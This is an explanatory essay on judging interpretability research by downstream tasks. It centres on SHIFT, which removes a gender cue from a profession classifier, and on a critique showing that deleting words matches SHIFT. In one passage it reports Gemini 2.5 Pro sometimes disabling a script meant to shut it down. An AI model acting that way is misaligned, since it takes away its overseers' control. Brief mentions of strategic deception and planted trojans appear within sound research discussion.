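# Testing interpretability on a downstream task: the SHIFT experiment in "Sparse Feature Circuits"

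## Why should an interpretability finding have to prove useful on a task?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the millions or billions of numerical weights that determine how a network turns a photograph into a label or a question into an answer. Nobody can work out the network's rules simply by reading these weights, so researchers look for structure in the trained network that a person can follow.

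When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its *activations*. A *feature* is a direction in the space of those activations, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers that can be strong, weak or absent. It often matches a concept that a person can name. Researchers find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the input. *Ablation* means switching off part of a model, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, to see or change what the model does.

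A *spurious cue* is a signal that predicts the training labels but that the classifier's builders do not want it to use. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Sam Marks gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays where all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy patients come from another. The detector learns to identify the hospital instead of pneumonia.

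Marks is also the first author of "Sparse Feature Circuits" (2024), which introduced SHIFT, a technique in which a person inspects the features a classifier relies on and ablates those irrelevant to the task. The paper tested SHIFT by using it to make a classifier of professions ignore gender. This is a *downstream task*, meaning that its goal does not refer to interpretability. Making a model more honest is also a downstream task, but finding the circuit for a behaviour is not, because only an interpretability method could accomplish it.

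### Illusory findings and unimportant ones

The case for downstream tasks rests on two worries Marks has about interpretability research. The first is that a finding may be illusory. His favourite example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. For a photograph of a bird, the map may highlight the outline, the eye and the beak, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the network recognises birds by these features.

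Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the map each time. Two of the methods they tried, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same picture no matter how many layers had been randomised. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and the Guided Backpropagation map still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produces very similar images.

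The result is narrower than is often assumed, since plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. For Integrated Gradients, the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but a numerical comparison that distinguished positive from negative values showed that the map had changed almost at once. Later, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed, as did plain backpropagation, on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Marks's summary of saliency maps as edge detectors is therefore too sweeping, and he concedes in a footnote that they may sometimes yield real insights.

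The dispute still supports his argument. Saliency maps were already popular when Adebayo and colleagues thought of testing them on a random network, and other researchers then had to work out whether that test was sound. New kinds of claim need new kinds of check, which tend to come late. A downstream task can avoid this delay because nobody has to foresee how a finding might be false.

Marks also worries that a finding may be true but not matter. He imagines a rounding problem in the language model GPT-2 that makes its internal representation of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times longer than it should be. That would be a fact about the model, but nobody could do anything with it. Findings that may be real steps towards a still very distant goal are more troubling. For example, some neuroscientists have long hoped for a strong truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing inspired by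 neuroscience works better than alcohol. The field may be a few discoveries short of a serum or hopelessly far from one, and it is hard to tell which from the discoveries themselves.

### What success on a task shows

An interpretability finding is less likely to be illusory or trivial if it lets its discoverers solve a problem nobody else can solve, because an illusory finding should fail when someone tries to use it and a trivial one should not help much. Marks thinks this holds even for toy problems.

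How much a success on a task shows depends on what else could have produced it. In a comment on SHIFT, Marks separates whether a method works as intended from whether it beats other methods. SHIFT might have failed because ablating the gender features left enough information about gender for the classifier to learn the cue anyway, so it is useful to know that it did not fail in that way. But a much simpler procedure, deleting the gendered words from the biographies, later turned out to do about as well. Marks concludes that SHIFT may work only because it amounts to deleting words, a possibility that its accuracy alone gave no reason to suspect.

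He thinks that when a simple baseline beats an interpretability method, people should conclude that the task was easier than it looked, so success on it is weaker evidence for the method than they supposed. They should also conclude that interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than they supposed, which counts against the whole field as well as the losing method. How much it counts against each depends on the case. If the winning baseline is itself arguably an interpretability technique, the result counts mostly against the losing method.

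Failure on a task is harder to interpret than success, because it counts against a finding only to the extent that the finding gave a reason to expect success. After Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results with classifiers built on SAE features, Marks argued that the experiment did not really test whether SAEs break activations down into the right concepts. He thought that even a perfect SAE might give classifiers that generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He was told that if SAEs are to be justified on practical grounds, they should help with tasks people care about, and this was one. It seems fair to say that some researchers had a reason to expect SAE classifiers to succeed and Marks did not.

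### The best baseline, and three kinds of demonstration

Marks's rule is that researchers should beat the best existing *baseline* (competing method), which may not be the best one they know of. Suppose someone proposes to make a model more honest by using its internals and a set of honesty-related examples. The baselines should include telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on them. These all take little effort, so if the new method does worse than any of them, there is no evidence yet that anyone needs it.

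The restrictions on competing methods matter as much as the choice of competitors, and Marks distinguishes three kinds of demonstration. In a *fair fight*, every method works under the same stated restrictions on data and access, even if the task is a toy. In a *no holds barred* demonstration, competitors may get around the restrictions, for example by collecting better data. A demonstration *in the wild* addresses a problem that people really face. The SHIFT experiment was a fair fight. Its rules excluded examples that would separate gender from profession, such as biographies of male nurses, and Marks admits that SHIFT would lose to someone free to collect or generate them.

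He asks researchers only for fair fights, because he thinks these already provide most of the validation. Whether anyone will meet the restricted problem in practice is a separate question, which he thinks arguments about the future can partly settle. This is the most debatable step in his case, because the rules of a fight can be the same for every competitor and still happen to favour interpretability.

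In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine learning is very good at producing a well-behaved model from data and some way of judging the model's outputs. If people can easily bring out and recognise a bad behaviour, they can usually train it away, and interpretability is unlikely to do better. He puts most work on steering models with demonstration data in this class, along with work on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Interpretability could help where the data are hard to get or the outputs are hard to judge. In the X-ray example, getting the missing data might require moving sick patients between hospitals. Marks grants that it is somewhat odd to start with a set of tools and ask which problems suit them.

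He also defines interpretability strictly, as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. This definition excludes a linear probe used only as a classifier, so when such a probe outperforms an interpretability technique, the better method comes from outside the field.

### Casper's engineering standard

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had made a harsher version of the argument in 2023, in a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view. Casper sees the basic difficulty as the usual lack of a known right answer to compare an explanation of a network with. Researchers have often fallen back on intuition. They look at a result, say what it seems to mean and stop there, treating a hypothesis as a conclusion. Casper adds that relying on intuition favours methods that explain simple mechanisms, because people grasp those easily, and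 encourages authors to show their best examples.

Measuring results does not by itself solve this problem. In most papers, researchers design the evaluation of their own method, which leaves them free to pick measures that make it look good. Casper included some of his own earlier work in this criticism. To avoid hand-picking examples, he took every paper with "interpretability" in its title from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. There were four, and he judged that none tied its evaluation to anything of practical value. Four papers are a tiny sample, and a title search is a crude way to select them.

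He wants interpretability tools to perform competitively on tasks an engineer would recognise. A researcher might use an interpretation to predict how a network will handle unusual inputs, guide a change to the network, or replace it with something simpler. Any tool that can do the job should have to meet the same standard, whether or not people call it an interpretability tool.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned this into a benchmark. They planted 12 *trojans* in an image classifier, hidden faults that make it give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. A smiley-face sticker made it answer "bullfrog", and a fork in the picture could make it answer "cicada". Because the researchers had chosen the triggers, they knew what a correct interpretation would be. They used nine methods to generate images from the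 network, then asked 1,000 people to look at the images and pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. The team also tested 16 saliency tools on an easier task, using images that already contained the trigger, and most did little better than an edge detector, if at all.

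These results are useful, but Casper and colleagues caution that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so debugging real faults may be harder than the benchmark. They are also unsure how heavily failure on the benchmark should count against a tool.

In May 2024 Casper applied the standard to the most prominent SAE research of the time. He published ten predictions about what the next SAE paper from the AI company Anthropic would and would not do, and scored them when it appeared. The paper did the first three things on the list, including a proof of concept for a useful type of task. It did none of the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour in a comparison with other methods. Casper called the experiments brilliant but the paper a disappointment. Some readers objected that the paper had shown the method working on a much larger model, which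 was worth learning, and had used features to steer the model's behaviour. Casper replied that Anthropic had not decided in advance which changes to attempt by steering, and had not compared the method with a baseline.

In the same post, Casper cited "Sparse Feature Circuits" as good recent work showing that SAEs can be useful on tasks of practical interest that the authors had not cherry-picked. The word-deletion result was not yet known, and by his own standard it undermines much of that praise.

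### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, had reorganised around a similar idea. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change in a talk the next day, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* he describes it as a move to research that the team can test on today's models.

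The team's motive came from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but the team did not know what the improvement meant or how much error was too much. It says it learned far more from trying SAEs on concrete tasks, where the results were often poor, and it cut back its SAE research as a result.

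The Google DeepMind team now wants each project to have a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards some larger goal in AI safety. In a footnote, the team describes this as extremely similar to Marks's downstream task, with one disagreement. Marks thinks success on a task is evidence that an insight is both real and significant. The team thinks such tasks help to produce true insights but not necessarily important ones, so it ties each task to a larger goal that researchers must defend separately. The team seems to be right, because outperforming every other method on a toy problem shows that a finding captures something real about the model, but researchers need a further argument to show that the problem resembles one that matters.

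The team warns that people can also optimise too hard for the proxy. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a carelessly built test but miss strategic deception.

Google DeepMind also demands that researchers try simple methods before elaborate ones. When the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning, without examining the network's internals, and guessed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model always complied. When the goal is to understand something rather than to promote a method, Google DeepMind considers a prediction that could have turned out false to be enough, and comparison with baselines matters less.

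*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) states the same position more broadly. It proposes judging interpretability work by how precisely it specifies an action outside interpretability, and by how well the researchers have tested that action. Like Casper, Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and they want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning too.

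### The case for curiosity

Not everyone accepts that usefulness is the right test. Bau (2025), a co-author of "Sparse Feature Circuits", answered Nanda in *In Defense of Curiosity* with an example from the history of science. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground his own lenses, built a telescope and saw the moons of Jupiter, although he had no practical reason to look at the sky. Bau thinks that AI raises equally large questions, about what thinking and meaning are, and that researchers should pursue them even if no application is in sight. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made the related point about planning that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world.

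Marks had anticipated something like this with an invented conversation in which Claude Shannon has to justify information theory to the head of AT&T, which owned his laboratory. Shannon can say that the theory is interesting in itself, that it has applications within information theory, or that it solves problems nobody else can solve. Marks prefers the last answer. One reader preferred the first, arguing that information theory proved useful far outside its original field and that its elegance was the best predictor of that usefulness.

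Elegance alone is rather weak evidence that a theory will prove useful, since mathematics is full of elegant structures that nobody has found a use for. A theory that still has no applications after a reasonable time is unlikely to prove useful, even if it is elegant. A first application is very likely better evidence of a theory's future than its elegance is. Once a theory has several applications, one more may be weaker evidence than its elegance.

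Google DeepMind goes further, conceding that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs. It reports that its team members disagree on the subject, and it wants some of the field to continue such work. But it thinks the next researcher to choose a project should probably lean towards the practical, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value warrants. This is a guess about how the field divides its time, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

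The two sides differ mainly over how long a line of research may go on without any practical result. Google DeepMind suggests stopping to check after about two weeks, or longer for slower kinds of research. Many scientists would find two weeks absurdly short. The two sides may disagree less than the Venetian story suggests about whether instruments need testing. Before Galileo announced any moons, he took his telescope up the bell tower of St Mark's and showed the senators ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for hours, so they could check the telescope by waiting for the ships to come into view.

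## How does SHIFT remove a gender cue without labels that isolate it?

SHIFT is for the extreme case in which the spurious cue predicts every training label, as the hospital does in Marks's example of a pneumonia detector. His example exaggerates a real study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. A network could identify where an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained to detect pneumonia scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

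In that study, the hospital was only a partial cue for pneumonia. Mount Sinai had many patients without pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health had some with it. The labels on these patients' X-rays are *disambiguating labels*, which are labels on examples where the cue and the intended signal disagree.

Ordinary methods for removing a spurious cue need labels that isolate it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses the standard Waterbirds test, in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against a mismatched background. The paper proposes retraining the network's last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background.

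Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested methods on training data in which an unwanted cue always matches the label. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, and wanted a classifier that used the vehicle. Two well-known methods, Group DRO and JTT, did no better than guessing on test images that mixed the pairs. Both give extra weight to the kinds of example that a classifier gets wrong, but a classifier that uses only the digit makes no mistakes in training.

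Lee and colleagues' method trains two classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on other images, then picks one. It reached over 75%, but it needs unlabelled images with mixed pairs, and usually a few labels. They noted that a person could sometimes choose between the classifiers without labels, by looking at heat maps of the part of the image each one was using. SHIFT relies on similar human judgement.

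### Classifiers that behave identically

Marks describes the general problem using two classifiers, C1 and C2. One uses the intended signal and the other uses the cue, but C1(x) = C2(x) for every available input x. Researchers therefore can't tell the classifiers apart by their outputs, only by how they produce those outputs. In the strict version of the problem, nobody has any inputs on which the classifiers would disagree. In a relaxed version, researchers have such inputs but no labels for them. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the strict version, although his experiment had only one classifier to judge.

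He cares about the problem mainly because people train language models by rewarding answers they approve of. As long as people can check the answers, a model that reports what it believes will earn the same rewards as one that reports what its overseers believe. The two models might answer harder questions differently, but as *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* points out, people could not then tell which model they had.

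Marks doubts that SHIFT can solve this case yet. A person would have to sort the model's features by hand, and a feature for "true" might look much the same as a feature for "true according to clever people".

### The biographies

The experiment uses a much easier example. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each biography opened with a sentence naming the person's occupation. They removed that sentence so that a classifier would have to predict the occupation from the rest, and they inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. In their invented example, the remaining text about a nurse called Nancy mentions patient support and diabetes, which are fair clues to her profession, but also contains "she" and "Nancy", which are clues to her gender.

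*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses only the professors and nurses from this collection. The *ambiguous set*, used for training, consists of male professors and female nurses. The *balanced set*, used for testing, contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The task is to use the ambiguous set to train a classifier that identifies professions correctly in the balanced set.

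"Sparse Feature Circuits" builds classifiers from two language models, the tiny Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, which was added after the first version of the paper. Each classifier is a linear probe trained to predict "professor" or "nurse" from the model's activations at one layer, averaged over all the words in a biography.

For Pythia, "Sparse Feature Circuits" chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies. For Gemma, many layers did equally well, so the paper used the balanced set for this one choice and picked the layer whose probe generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. Gemma's final accuracy is therefore more informative than the size of its improvement.

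### Finding the influential features

SHIFT begins by finding the features that contribute most to the classifier's answers. An SAE rewrites an activation x, which is a list of numbers, as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a feature, a direction of length 1, and the f in front of it measures how strongly that feature is active. For any given input, most f values are zero and none is negative. The term b is constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Marks and colleagues keep the error in the sum, so the total equals the original activation and the model behaves as before until someone changes a feature. Ablating features therefore leaves any gender information in the error unchanged.

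"Sparse Feature Circuits" applies SAEs at several points in every layer. The SAEs for Pythia were trained for the paper on about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and those for Gemma come from the published Gemma Scope set.

To measure a feature's influence, they ask how much worse the classifier would do without it. Let m be the classifier's loss on a biography x with the correct label y:

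m = −log C(y|x)

Here C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a lower loss is better. If a feature has activation a, its *indirect effect* (IE) is the change in loss from setting a to zero and letting the rest of the model run as usual:

IE = m(x, with a set to 0) − m(x)

A positive score means that the feature helped the classifier. In the ambiguous set, gender predicts every label, so a gender feature helps just as a profession feature does, and the scores cannot be used to tell the two apart.

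Measuring the effects exactly would require a separate run of the model for each feature, and each SAE has thousands of them. Calculus gives a cheaper estimate. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation increases, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the features at once. The estimate is then

IE ≈ −a × ∂m/∂a

For example, suppose a feature has activation 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation. Setting the feature to zero should then raise the loss by about 0.6.

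This treats the loss as a straight line, and Marks and colleagues found that it underestimates some effects in the early layers. They therefore averaged the gradient at ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 0.9a. This takes more computation but is noticeably more accurate.

The researchers added up each feature's estimated effects over all the words in a biography, averaged these totals across biographies, and kept the features with large averages, whether positive or negative. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

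### Judging, ablating and retraining

The researchers then looked at each feature on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages where a feature is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession. One rejected Pythia feature is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". One that they kept is active on nursing words such as "nurse" and "RN".

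With Gemma, the researchers also left alone some features that are active mainly on a marker at the start of the text. These features can have large effects on the output, but the researchers could not interpret them.

This inspection adds information that the labels lack, because the person doing it knows that the classifier is supposed to identify professions. One reader objected that it also brings in extra data. The passages on Neuronpedia come from a large general collection of text, which must include some male nurses, so the experiment may be closer to the relaxed version of the problem. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been enough. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that is active on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considers that hypothesis rather crazy. He admits that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss with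 larger models and subtler behaviour.

Marks and colleagues also say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the cue in advance, and the procedure doesn't require that knowledge. But the experiment did not test this claim, because the people who sorted these features had built the gender cue into the data themselves.

SHIFT then sets the rejected features to zero whenever the model runs. This can also make the classifier worse at recognising professions, so an optional last step retrains the linear probe, but not the language model, on the same ambiguous biographies. Retraining is risky because gender still predicts every label in them, so the new probe could pick up any gender information left after the ablation.

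### Results

The table gives the percentages Marks and colleagues report on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier would be right if "nurse" meant "woman" and "professor" meant "man", so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the profession accuracy for the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with the true profession labels. The two *skylines* use the balanced set to choose which features or neurons to ablate, which SHIFT is not allowed to do. Concept bottleneck probing is a competing method based on keywords.

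| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random feature ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
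| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining does about as well as the oracle on both models, although its worst-group accuracy on Pythia is 2.9 points lower. The retrained probes mostly did not go back to using gender.

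Some arithmetic on the published table makes the change easier to see. Let a now stand for profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, and let b stand for profession accuracy on female professors and male nurses, who do not. Since the four groups are equal in size,

profession accuracy = (a + b) / 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

The second formula contains 1 − b because correctly calling a male nurse a nurse counts as getting his gender wrong. Solving the two equations for the original Pythia classifier gives an a of about 99% and a b of about 25%, so it was almost perfect on people who fitted the pattern but misclassified about three-quarters of those who did not. After SHIFT with retraining, a is about 95% and b about 91%, a loss of about 4 points on the first kind of biography and a gain of about 67 on the second.

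The same calculation shows what retraining did for Gemma. For the original classifier, a was nearly 100% and b was about 36%. After ablation alone, a was 77.5% and b was 74.5%. The small gap between them means the classifier had almost stopped relying on gender, but the fall in a means it had become much worse at classifying the people who fitted the pattern.

Gemma's worst group, at 50.0%, must be either male nurses or female professors, and the other of the two must have scored about 99%. This suggests that the ablated classifier predicted one profession far too often, which a new probe could easily correct. Retraining raised Gemma's profession accuracy by 19 points, compared with about 8 from ablation. For Pythia, ablation accounted for about 27 of the 31 points gained.

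### The competing methods

Ablating the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing, so ablation alone does not explain the improvement. But this control is weak. Each Pythia SAE has tens of thousands of features, of which on average no more than about 215 are active on a given token, so most features picked at random would have had little to do with the biographies. Choosing at random from the 67 influential features would have been a harder test of the researchers' judgement.

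Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with *neurons*, the individual numbers in a model's activations, instead of SAE features. They gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. For example, one neuron had positive values on words starting with a capital letter and negative values on many other words with no obvious theme. Raters recruited from a group of machine learning researchers scored the interpretability of the Pythia features most influential on this task at an average of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

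This approach did not work even when the balanced set was used to pick the neurons. The neuron skyline reached a worst-group accuracy of only 41.5% on Pythia and did worse than the original classifier on Gemma. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in detecting gender are also useful for detecting profession.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes the neuron skyline as having an unfair advantage because it uses labels that SHIFT does not. But the skyline may also have been at a disadvantage, since it removed only as many neurons as SHIFT removed features. In the paper's separate tests on grammar, about 100 features and error terms explained most of Pythia's performance, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half.

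The feature skyline ablates the 55 or 43 features that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. SHIFT without retraining does about as well on Pythia and somewhat worse on Gemma, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their choice of features was optimal or nearly so. That conclusion is too strong. Removing the features that contribute most to gender accuracy doesn't necessarily leave the best profession classifier, so the skyline is not an upper limit on SHIFT's performance. On Pythia, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy is 76.0%, compared with 62.9% for the skyline.

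That 62.9% is doubtful. The skyline's other two scores imply an average of 84.2% for male nurses and female professors, so if one of these groups scored 62.9%, the other would have to score more than 100%. If the 62.9% belonged to one of the other two groups, the remaining group would have to score even higher. Either the four groups were not quite equal in size or the table contains an error.

Concept bottleneck probing is the strongest competing method in the table. The researchers chose 20 keywords, half related to nursing (such as "hospital" and "triage") and half to academic life (such as "tenure" and "dissertation"). They measured how similar the model's activations for each biography were to its activations for each keyword, then trained a probe on only these 20 similarities. Without access to the original activations, the probe has much less opportunity to learn gender.

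On Gemma, concept bottleneck probing reached 90.2% profession accuracy, against 95.0% for SHIFT with retraining, and its gender accuracy was slightly closer to 50%. The profession accuracy gap was wider on Pythia, at 83.3% against 93.1%. Both methods rely on a person's knowledge of the task. Concept bottleneck probing requires someone to list the relevant concepts in advance, while SHIFT only requires them to recognise irrelevant ones. That could be an advantage when the relevant concepts are hard to list, but a few keywords cover nursing and academic life quite well.

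In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks says this was the only reasonable baseline he and his colleagues could think of that didn't need disambiguating labels. They overlooked deleting the gendered words, which De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried on the same biographies in 2019.

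## Did the experiment need sparse autoencoders?

The experiment did not need sparse autoencoders on Pythia. In 2025 a critic reran the Pythia version and matched SHIFT's accuracy without an SAE, by deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the remaining text. The critic also showed that SHIFT itself works on Pythia largely by switching off features for individual words.

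### Where the gender cue sits

A language model first looks up each token in a table to get a fixed list of numbers, called the token's *embedding*. Later layers mix information between tokens, so the activations for "her" come to depend on the words before it. Before this mixing, a feature can depend only on the token itself, so ablating it changes the activations for "she" in the same way in every biography.

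Marks and colleagues ablated 55 Pythia features, 10 of which came from this point. The critic ablated these 10 alone and then the other 45 alone, without retraining the probe, following a test that other researchers had already run.

| Pythia features ablated | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| The 10 just after the embedding | 85.6 | 72.3 |
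| The other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76 |

Ablating the 10 embedding features raised profession accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.6 for all 55. But ablating only the other 45 raised it by about 22 points, so the two gains must overlap heavily. This is probably because information about gender enters the model with words such as "she" and "his", and features in later layers pass it on. Researchers can block it at the embeddings or in later layers, though blocking it in later layers seems to miss more, since accuracy for the worst group then reached only 58.5%.

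The cue is unsurprisingly in the words, since the dataset's gender labels came from the pronouns. A professor counts as male if the biography uses "he".

### Deleting the words

The critic removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies, then trained a linear probe on the ambiguous set in the usual way. At layer 1 of Pythia, the probe reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% for the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

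With a different model, the critic did not need any layers after the embedding. A probe on the average of the embeddings reached 92.7% after training on the ambiguous set without the gendered words. Such a probe has no access to word order. If e(t) is the embedding of token t, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant, the score for a biography of n tokens is

score = b + (s(t₁) + s(t₂) + … + s(tₙ)) / n, where s(t) = w · e(t)

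Every token therefore has one fixed score, and the probe averages these scores. Deleting "she" removes its whole score from the sum. Ablating a gender feature v that is active on "she" with strength f removes only f(w · v) from that score. But "she" has little meaning apart from gender, so the two operations have nearly the same effect. They are less similar for SHIFT on Pythia, where several layers lie between the embedding and the probe.

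An oracle probe trained on the balanced set, using the same embeddings, scored only 89%. A probe trained on worse data would not normally beat the oracle, and the critic notes that this one did so with one particular random seed. The 0.6-point gap between word deletion and SHIFT on Pythia is therefore too small to show that either method is better.

The comparison is less clean than it looks because the two methods used different layers. SHIFT's classifier used layer 4, where the word-deletion probe reached only 86.5%. The critic used layer 1 for word deletion and does not explain why. If the critic chose it by looking at scores on the balanced set, word deletion benefited from labels that SHIFT was not allowed to use. Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 for its accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies, and nobody seems to have reported which layer they would have chosen by the same criterion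 with the gendered words deleted.

Still, the task is to build a good profession classifier, and the rules don't require a competitor to use layer 4. A competitor could justify choosing an earlier layer without labels, because the model has had less chance there to infer the missing information from context. The short deletion list left in first names and words such as "mother", and by layer 4 the model may have combined these clues into a fairly strong signal of gender. SHIFT may have done better at that layer because its features captured some of this signal. A longer list might close the gap.

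Word deletion also needs only a short list of words, whereas SHIFT needed SAEs trained on about 2 billion tokens and a person to inspect 67 features. Marks accepts that word deletion matches SHIFT under the same restrictions. The critic re-examined only the SHIFT experiment on Pythia, but thinks the criticism also applies to the one on Gemma because the fault lies in the dataset.

### Would SHIFT work where word deletion fails?

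The critic thinks these biographies are too easy a test for SHIFT, but does not think SHIFT is a bad method. A defender of SHIFT might go further and argue that word deletion works when the cue is in a few known words, while there seems to be no reason why SHIFT should fail when the cue is elsewhere.

Marks thinks this defence might be right but finds it shaky. SHIFT worked as intended but did not beat the alternatives. If it succeeded only because it amounts to deleting words, it should fail on the same tasks as word deletion. Marks says he will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails.

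The embedding result lends some support to this worry. If the cue were a style of writing that no single word carries, SHIFT would work only if the SAEs had a feature for that style, a person recognised it, and ablating it left the intended signal intact. The 10 embedding features tested none of these conditions. The later features tested them a little, and Marks counts the results without embedding features, on both Pythia and Gemma, as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more widely. "Very weak" seems right, because a feature in a later layer may still be little more than a detector for the word "she".

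Marks is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder cue, but he still holds the argument that led him to it. He thinks interpretability is well suited to removing a cue without labels that isolate it, because almost no other technique can even attempt this. His argument doesn't require SAEs to find the model's true concepts. He is happy to treat them as a fancy kind of clustering loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, and he believes that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. His position is reasonable, but the claim that almost no other technique can attempt the task is harder to maintain now that a list of pronouns has succeeded at it.

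### Finding a cue nobody has noticed

One remaining difference between the two methods is that deleting gendered words requires first suspecting that gender matters, while a person reading through the influential features might notice a cue they had not thought of. Marks mentions this as a minor advantage of SHIFT.

Elsewhere, however, Marks says the experiment impressed him mainly because people could remove a known spurious cue without labels that isolated it. He is not sure interpretability is useful for discovering such cues. He attributes perhaps 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters.

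The experiment is hard to defend as a test of either removing a known cue or discovering an unknown one. Deleting words removes a known cue equally well. Word deletion can't discover an unknown cue, but the experiment isn't evidence that SHIFT can, because the researchers had built the cue into the data. Other simple methods would also compete with SHIFT at discovery. For example, in a classifier that gives each word a fixed score, "she" and "he" would probably have some of the most extreme scores, and anyone who printed the list would notice them.

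### Outside data and human judgement

The objection that SHIFT uses outside data applies to more than the passages on Neuronpedia, since the SAEs and the language model were both trained on general text. Marks's strict version of the problem allows this because he thinks researchers should be free to use any unlabelled text they have, including a model's training data.

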